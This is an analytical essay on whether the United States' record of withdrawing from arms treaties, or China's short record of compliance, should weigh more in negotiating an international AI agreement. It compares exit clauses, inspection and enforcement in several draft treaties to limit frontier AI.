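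On this theory, if Russia valued New START more than the INF Treaty, it could break the INF Treaty without giving others much reason to expect it to break New START. The survey in which Americans judged South Korea is consistent with this, since their doubts were weaker for later agreements that were less related to the broken one.

The theory's weakness is that outsiders can't observe how much a state values a treaty. They mostly infer it from whether the state complies, so they can explain any record afterwards but have trouble predicting the next decision. For example, Moscow apparently breached the ABM Treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar to avoid the expense of building in the far north, a motive that had no bearing on most other treaties. Observers in 1983 didn't know this. Under the theory, they should have taken the breach as a bad sign for many lesser agreements, because Moscow valued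 the ABM Treaty highly.

Downs and Jones also warn against mistaking punishment for a judgment about reliability. If governments feared that a violator would break its next promise, they would reduce cooperation where they were most vulnerable. But they usually impose sanctions where the violator will suffer most. Sanctions in an unrelated field are therefore weak evidence that a breach has ruined a state's general reputation.

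A clean record can also mislead. Downs and Jones draw on a model by the economist Joel Sobel, in which a player keeps its word while the stakes are low so that it can profit from breaking it when they rise. Small trial agreements are less informative if the other side knows they are trials.

### Do governments look at the record at all?

Some political scientists doubt that past behaviour matters much, a view that *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) describes and then disputes. The doubters' research concerns resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war, rather than its willingness to keep treaties.

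Jonathan Mercer argues that leaders explain a rival's retreat by the circumstances of the crisis, so the rival does not get a reputation for weakness. When the rival does something they dislike, such as standing firm, they are more likely to blame its character. If the same is true of treaties, a rival's violations would damage its reputation, and years of compliance would do little to repair it. But Mercer's theory is about crises, and treaty partners have more time to check facts.

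Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and US–Soviet relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted their opponents' behaviour from whether those opponents had backed down before. In his view, power and the interests at stake explain these decisions far better.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that leaders use a rival's past behaviour, among other evidence, to work out its interests. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already absorbed that information and are concentrating on newer signs, such as troop movements. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore argue that researchers should look for the effects of reputation earlier, when a government decides whom to challenge.

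The test used records of 2,332 threats, displays of force and clashes between states from 1816 to 2001. A state got a bad mark if it yielded in a dispute without using force. The mark counted in full the next year and then faded by a tenth a year until it disappeared.

One study found that, after allowing for how many disputes a state had been in, a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Challenges from countries outside the original dispute also became more likely, but by a smaller amount, about 60 percent.

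A state that had just yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other subjects had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect. This fits the idea that a state has separate reputations for separate subjects.

Challengers have good reason to study a state's record carefully, because they risk war when they act on it. But the results measure whether others challenged a state, not whether it backed down again. In 1982 Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that Britain's behaviour since the Suez crisis of 1956 showed it would not use force to keep its old colonies. That record influenced Argentina's decision to invade the Falkland Islands, but it was misleading, and Britain fought a war to take them back.

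Evidence from alliances bears more directly on treaty-keeping. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research finding that states that honour alliance commitments are more sought after as partners and get better terms than states that break them. More recent scholarship also tends to support their view. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* notes growing agreement that reputations exist and attach to both states and leaders, while the review *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* describes a step towards consensus that reputation matters under certain conditions. Press's doubts are still a useful caution against giving a state's history more weight than its present interests.

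### When the government changes

A record may be out of date if the people who made it have left office. *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (Brewster 2009) and a shorter essay from the same year, *The limits of reputation on compliance*, start from the fact that governments decide whether to comply, while much of the damage to the state's reputation may come later. A leader with two years left in office may care mainly about those two years. Other governments also follow elections and may not expect a new president to behave like the last one.

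Brewster illustrates this with the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators said violated the Geneva Conventions. If other governments blamed the Bush administration, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed what American voters would tolerate, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the freedom the US system gives presidents in foreign affairs, repair might take a constitutional change or a long run of consistent practice. In that last case, a president has little reason to protect the country's reputation, because no single government can do much to change it.

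Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that, for resolve at least, states faced the effects of having backed down whether or not the responsible leader was still in power. Russia's biological weapons programme suggests that the effect of a change of government can be temporary. Yeltsin admitted the programme, which Gorbachev's government had denied, but according to the United States, Russia then returned to secrecy.

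### Has leaving become an American habit?

Each of Brewster's three explanations fits part of the American record. The president's party clearly matters. Republican presidents George W. Bush and Donald Trump made all three withdrawals from arms treaties in the table, and Trump also left the Iran nuclear deal. Joe Biden, a Democrat, announced support for extending New START the day after he took office.

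Voters are similarly divided. Riehl's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports a July 2020 online survey of 1,026 Americans. About 68 percent of Republicans supported leaving Open Skies, while 75 percent of Democrats opposed it. On the INF Treaty, the figures were 73 and 74 percent. Voters often follow their party's leaders on subjects far from their daily lives, so these answers may reflect Trump's decisions more than they explain them.

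The US constitutional system makes it easier to leave a treaty than to rejoin it. A president can leave a treaty without a vote in Congress, but joining a new one normally takes two-thirds of the Senate. Barack Obama did not restore the ABM limits, and Joe Biden did not return to Open Skies. Partners could hope for a quick American return to the Paris climate agreement, which did not need a Senate vote, but they had much less reason to expect a quick return to arms control treaties.

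The longer history is also evidence against blaming one president. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases between 1945 and 2024, about two a year, in which the United States withdrew support from international agreements or organisations. The cases were not confined to recent decades or to leaders who preferred to act alone. The list shows that leaving is an old American practice, but it covers far more than arms control, so it doesn't show how often the United States leaves weapons treaties.

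The largest single batch of withdrawals came on 7 January 2026, when the White House told US agencies in a memorandum to take "immediate steps" to stop funding and taking part in more than 60 organisations. The list ranged from the UN's framework treaty on climate change to forums on cyber-crime and cultural heritage, according to *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*, from Inside Climate News. Some legal experts thought it could take months or years to establish whether such orders could legally withdraw the US from all of them.

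Most of these bodies have nothing to do with weapons, so on Downs and Jones's reasoning, leaving them is weak evidence of how the United States will treat arms control agreements. Leaving the climate treaty is more troubling for future partners, because the Senate approved it in 1992 and a president still decided to leave more than thirty years later.

New START expired at the end of its full term, a month after the memorandum, without the United States withdrawing from it. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) recounts that Moscow offered to keep the main limits afterwards and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A senior State Department official said that the old limits failed to curb Russia's arsenal and left out China's growing one, according to The Washington Times (2026). Declining to renew the limits is different from withdrawing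 from the treaty while it was in force. Riehl had expected a Republican president to withdraw from New START, but Trump stayed in it throughout his first term and for the first year of his second.

Two Republican presidents left arms treaties that they thought no longer served the United States, and the Democrats who followed them did not bring those treaties back. This pattern is narrower than a general habit of leaving. A partner negotiating a long agreement should therefore consider future presidents as well as the one who signs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Republican president has a 50 percent chance of leaving a given agreement during a four-year term, a Democrat has a 10 percent chance, and each party wins half the time. The chance of exit would then be 30 percent per term and 66 percent over twelve years, whoever signed the agreement.

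### China's short record

China has left none of the treaties in the table, but it never joined most of them. It was not a party to the ABM, INF, START, New START, CFE or Open Skies treaties, so it had no chance to leave or cheat on them. A state with a 20 percent chance of breaking any given treaty would still have a clean record 64 percent of the time after two treaties, but only 7 percent of the time after twelve. China's record is also not quite clean. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, and the State Department believes it had an offensive germ programme, which it has never declared, until at least the late 1980s. The department treats this as a concern rather than an established violation. Newsday reported that in February 2026 a US official gave what he called newly declassified details of an alleged secret Chinese nuclear test in 2020. China denies the charge, and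 the test would have broken a voluntary moratorium rather than a treaty in force. China has also publicly rejected talks on a three-way nuclear treaty, according to AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026). That refusal is evidence of how willing China is to accept limits, but not of whether it would keep the limits it accepted.

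## Which record matters more for an AI agreement with an exit clause?

Most proposals to limit advanced AI depend on the United States and China, which lead its development. The United States has a record of openly leaving arms agreements, while China has joined too few for its record to be very informative. How much a history of leaving or cheating should count depends on the AI agreement's purpose. Cheating matters more if the agreement is meant to keep rivals roughly level. If it has to prevent something irreversible, a history of leaving matters at least as much, because one lawful exit may be enough to defeat the agreement.

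### No binding limits to leave

The United States and China have so far agreed on talks, a warning channel and some general principles. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans rather than AI would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

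On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

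Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved when militaries use AI. He left the scope uncertain by referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much smaller category (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the principle would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

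As of early December 2026, the two countries have no binding limit on AI that either could lawfully leave. A government could abandon the arrangements by not answering messages.

Either government could also secretly ignore the principle on military AI. Outsiders can't see how much of a decision a commander has left to software, just as Russia couldn't see what software the American launchers in Romania contained.

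The incident channel could still provide some evidence of whether each government gives warning. If American intelligence learned of a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory and China had sent no alert, the United States would have reason to doubt its later promises of notice. But the evidence would be weak, because the two governments have not publicly defined what counts as a serious incident.

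### Exit terms in three drafts

Researchers have drafted AI agreements with real limits, and three of the drafts have exit terms specific enough to compare. The oldest, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Its supreme-interests clause, borrowed from nuclear treaties, would require a departing state only to name the extraordinary events behind its decision and wait six months.

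*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the supreme-interests test but attaches far heavier consequences to leaving. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation, and want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft starts from the same cap of 10^24 operations and adds controls on chips and research.

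A state leaving this agreement would give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. It would send its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment to a place abroad approved by the agreement's leading members, or permanently disable them. If credible evidence later showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, other states could take "protective actions" against it, ranging from cyber sabotage to, as a last resort, military strikes. Unlike the ABM and INF treaties, the draft does not require a departing state to name the events that led it to withdraw.

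Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a five-year cap on training. A new organisation would use that time to work out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

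| | 2023 draft | 2025 draft | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Training cap | Training cap, chip controls, research bans | Training cap |
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | 5 years, perhaps 2 more |
| Notice period | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Must the leaver name the events? | Yes | No | Not spelled out |
| Duties before leaving | Keep to the treaty | Also give up or disable chips and chip-making equipment | Keep to the agreement |
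| Special measures after leaving | None | Protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence | None |

Finke chose a four-month notice period by imagining a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap before this country catches up. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might hold the members back for too long.

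A short notice period therefore protects a state that has a good reason to leave, but it gives the remaining partners less time to respond. The 12 months in Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft are better for those partners. However, that draft gives a member worried about an outsider almost no reason to leave, because a state that has handed over its chips can't race the outsider. Scher and colleagues instead rely on the members to stop the outsider together.

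If no outsider had a realistic chance of building leading AI systems, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. The paper cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no member could leave before the end of 1936, and disputes over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The naval treaty only partly supports this advice. It kept Japan in for the minimum term, but Japan gave notice almost as soon as it could and had already broken the limits on cruisers. Finke also warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. Without an exit clause, a government that badly wanted out would have to persuade the others to let it leave, wait for the term to end or cheat. Waiting is easier in a five-year agreement than in one with no end date, so the advice suits Finke's proposal better than the 2025 draft.

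### What inspectors could see

The danger of cheating under these agreements depends on how long others would take to notice. Training a leading model currently takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A data centre that houses them uses a lot of power, gives off heat and moves large amounts of data, which gives clues even to inspectors who aren't allowed inside.

Scher and colleagues do not think outside clues would be enough. They want some combination of tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on the chips and on-site inspectors. The nuclear industry has precedents for this. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

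Inspectors who find the chips must also determine how they are used, because the same chips can run existing models or train new ones. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running models did, so inspectors could limit a site to running models by allowing only slow cables. It is harder to tell whether an existing model is doing forbidden work, such as research that would help create superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to such research. Models have improved a great deal since then, so inspectors would probably find this harder now.

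Secret government sites are another difficulty. Armed forces and intelligence agencies own large computing centres that have nothing to do with AI, and they will not want foreigners inside. The 2025 draft allows less intrusive methods at these sites, but a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it there.

Algorithms are even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a project with many researchers and chips, but a smaller effort might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to the leading work. Interviewing most of that group is feasible, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and nobody could watch them all.

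Progress in algorithms would also make hidden training easier over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The 2025 draft sets its ban at 10^24 operations and leaves training runs below 10^22 unmonitored. At the historical rate, a system that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years. Someone could then build the forbidden system elsewhere even if inspectors were watching every large data centre.

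The 2025 draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. Finke's cap does not ban research, and Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under it. Cheating under Finke's proposal could be much harder to detect near the end of the five years than at the start.

### Months of exposure under an AI agreement

In the exposure model, a partner is exposed for as long as it takes to respond. An exit shortens that exposure by the notice period, while a covert breach lengthens it by the detection lag. For a country that has to build a new data centre before it can respond, Finke's figures suggest a response time of about 4 to 12 months. The upper figure is the fastest planned construction time for a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

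With a response time of four months, all three notice periods are long enough and an exit causes no exposure. The table uses 12 months instead. Its detection lags are invented because there are no past AI inspections to base them on. The last three columns show how many times more likely than a breach an exit would have to be to do the same expected harm.

| What the cheat hides | Detection lag (months) | Exposure after breach (months) | With 4 months' notice | With 6 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
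|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large training site | 3 | 15 | 1.9 | 2.5 | No number is enough |
| A medium-sized group of chips | 12 | 24 | 3 | 4 | No number is enough |
| A small research project | 36 | 48 | 6 | 8 | No number is enough |

Good inspection makes a state's record of withdrawal matter more relative to its record of cheating. Suppose a partner thinks the state is three times as likely to withdraw as to cheat. If the agreement covers only large training sites, which inspectors can watch closely, the partner should worry more about withdrawal under a four- or six-month notice period. If the agreement also covers research, which is harder to inspect, the partner should worry more about cheating.

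A country that already runs large data centres could respond in much less than four months. It could switch them from serving customers to training new models as soon as its partner's notice period ended. A cap on training would still allow these data centres, so both sides could prepare openly.

A country short of chips could take much longer to respond. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own, AsiaOne reported. If China needed 36 months to respond, an American exit would leave it exposed for 32 months with four months' notice and for 24 months with a year's notice. A secret American training site that China discovered after three months would leave it exposed for 39 months. An exit with four months' notice would therefore do the same expected harm as such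 a breach if it were only 1.2 times as likely.

China would therefore have more reason to worry about the American habit of leaving treaties than the United States would about a Chinese exit. This may overstate the difference, since Bessent was defending American chip policy when he spoke, and Finke puts the best Chinese models only about seven months behind the best American ones.

### When one exit is enough

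The exposure model assumes that a partner can eventually restore its position. This is fair for an agreement meant to keep two rivals level, for instance by capping AI for military planning. If one rival leaves after fair warning, the other can leave too and build the same systems. Both lose the savings and safety of restraint, but neither gains a lasting advantage.

Scher and colleagues have a different purpose. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would plausibly lead to human extinction, whoever built it. The other parties to an agreement could not recover from that, and racing to build their own version would add to the danger. Advance notice of withdrawal would be useful only if it gave them time to change the departing state's mind or stop it.

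One exit could also lead to others. If the United States left such an agreement, China would have little reason to keep restraining itself, and Scher and colleagues expect that other countries might follow a state that left in order to race. A lawful exit would then restart the race the agreement was meant to end.

In a hypothetical comparison, one state has a 30 percent chance of leaving an agreement and never cheats, while another has a 10 percent chance of cheating and never leaves.

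- For an agreement that keeps rivals level, suppose the exit causes 8 months of exposure and the breach 48.
- For an agreement that must prevent a disaster, suppose an exit leads to the disaster half the time.
- If building the forbidden system takes a large site, inspectors catch most cheats early, and a breach leads to disaster 20 percent of the time. If a small project is enough, the figure is 80 percent.
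- If a leaver really gives up its chips and a large site is necessary, an exit leads to disaster only 5 percent of the time.

| Type of agreement | Expected harm from the leaver | Expected harm from the cheat | Which record should count more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rivals level | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | Cheating |
| Prevents disaster, large site needed | 15 percent | 2 percent | Leaving |
| Prevents disaster, small project enough | 15 percent | 8 percent | Leaving |
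| Prevents disaster, large site needed, leaver gives up its chips | 1.5 percent | 2 percent | Cheating, slightly |

Each state behaves the same way in every row, and only the agreement changes. The third row also shows a limit to the 2025 draft's exit terms. If a small project were enough to build superintelligence, a state could build it after handing over its large clusters.

The comparison leaves out how cheating affects other members. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and racing themselves. Suppose a known cheat's membership raises the chance that its partner leaves by 20 percentage points, and half of such exits end in disaster. The cheat's figure in the second row then rises from 2 percent to 12 percent, which is still better than the leaver's 15 percent, but not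 by much. The INF Treaty ended in a similar way, after one side very probably violated it and the other withdrew.

The parties may also disagree about what their agreement is for. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to halt AI development. In November 2026 Bessent still wanted American companies to keep their technological lead. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest would treat even a strict agreement as a way to avoid falling behind, and would find an exit with fair notice acceptable. A partner that feared extinction would see the same exit as a catastrophe, so it should give more weight to that government's record of leaving treaties than the government itself would think fair.

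### Would enforcement make trust unnecessary?

Wagman argued in September 2026 that countries do not need to trust each other if restraint is enforceable. On this view, a partner's record hardly matters, because the partner could not cheat or race even if it wanted to.

Several proposals are meant to make this possible. Finke describes a scheme in which members hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. New chips could also require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Alternatively, members could put important facilities in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

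If these methods worked, a state's past would matter less to its partner's safety. A state that habitually withdraws from agreements would lose its chips when it left, and a state that cheats could use only chips that others had not found. Even then, the agreement would still need partners who stay.

The methods would take time to build and install. Scher and colleagues think current technology for remote monitoring probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit, so until better devices existed, inspectors would have to stay on site or the owner would have to turn the chips off. A state that withdrew during those years would do so before the locks were in place. The locks also wouldn't affect chips without them, and China is trying to build its own chip supply chain.

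Enforcement also depends on which members remain. In the 2025 draft, the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council, which runs the agreement and decides whether a member has broken it. If one of them left, the council would lose half its original members and the agreement would lose much of its power to impose sanctions. A small country that left would face pressure from both, but if either of the two left, the other would be the only country of comparable strength and would have to enforce the terms alone.

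Force is an especially doubtful answer in that case. Scher and colleagues cite the US-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 and operations against Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for military action and sabotage, but neither country had nuclear weapons. For North Korea, which did, they cite only sanctions. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so a leader who wanted to leave the agreement might not believe a threat to do it.

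A mutual switch has a different weakness because either side could use it as a weapon. A government that expects its partner to quit would hesitate to let that partner disable the computers its economy depends on. Each side would therefore need some trust in the other before agreeing to the switch, even though the switch is meant to replace trust. Enforcement looks most useful in the later years of an agreement, while records of leaving and cheating matter most when the parties are deciding whether to set up that enforcement.

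Finke assumes that members could not disable each other's chips. A great power's main reason to comply would then be that a violation would damage its reputation. If so, negotiators should study each other's records more closely for an agreement like Finke's than for one that gives members this control.

### Matching the terms to the record

An agreement can include terms that address a particular partner's record. For a state that often leaves, the simplest is a longer notice period, which gives partners more time and can delay the final decision until after an election. If a US president must give 12 months' notice, any notice given in the last quarter of a four-year term leaves the final decision to the next president, who could revoke it before it took effect. With a four-month notice period, this applies only to the last twelfth of the term, and with a 24-month period, to the last half.

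A long notice period would slow members' response to an outsider building a dangerous system, which is the danger that worries Finke. A draft could reduce this delay by setting a long notice period as the rule and allowing a shorter one when the other members, or a technical body, confirmed that an outsider was building such a system. A member could still leave on its own judgment, but it would need that confirmation to leave quickly.

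Other terms could discourage withdrawal. The members could agree to forbid it in the first few years, as many investment treaties do. They could also make their concessions in small, matching steps, so that neither side could wait for the other to disable its chips and then withdraw. This would help avoid a repeat of what happened with the Iran deal, which the United States left after Iran had done much of the work that was hardest to reverse.

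Inspection is the better remedy for suspected cheating, since a state that cheats doesn't need an exit clause. The 2025 draft includes auditors inside high-risk organisations, interviews with researchers, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers matter most where satellites and power meters are useless, such as in small research groups. They would probably be easier to find in an open society, so a state whose partner is a closed society should ask for more inspectors on site.

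The draft lets members request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. These inspections are weaker than they look because each one needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The accused state also has to approve the inspectors. Twenty-four hours is too short to move a data centre, but it may be long enough to delete software. A side that suspects the other of cheating should insist that the accused state has no vote.

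Stronger exit terms can do harm without stronger inspection. The unscrupulous government from the earlier example gains 10 points by escaping a limit and loses 20 if others catch it cheating. The table shows what it does when it would lose 7 points by leaving and when the other members raise that loss to 12.

| Chance of being caught cheating | If leaving costs 7 | If leaving costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
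| 20 percent | Cheats | Cheats |
| 40 percent | Leaves | Cheats |
| 60 percent | Leaves | Complies |

If the chance of being caught is 40 percent, the heavier consequences for leaving lead a government that would have left openly to cheat instead, because cheating still gains it 2 points on average while leaving now loses it 2. It complies only when the consequences of leaving outweigh the benefit of escaping the limit and the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. Heavy consequences for leaving, like those in the 2025 draft, therefore need inspectors who can find most violations. If inspectors can't do that for small research projects, allowing open exit with light consequences may be the safer choice for that part of an agreement.

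The rules on chips also depend on the agreement's purpose. If both sides keep working data centres under inspection, each can respond quickly when the other leaves, which suits an agreement meant to keep them level. But a state that left could start building a dangerous system just as quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They still prefer to keep the chips, because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors could track its use. A partner that doubted the United States would stay might reasonably prefer dismantling them, because of the longer delay.

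An agreement between the United States and China would need terms that guard against both withdrawal and cheating. China could cite the American record of withdrawal to ask for long notice and equal steps. The United States could ask for intrusive inspection because China's record is short and its government is secretive. But the United States might also cheat on a limit covering small AI projects, which are easier to hide than missiles, and China might also withdraw.
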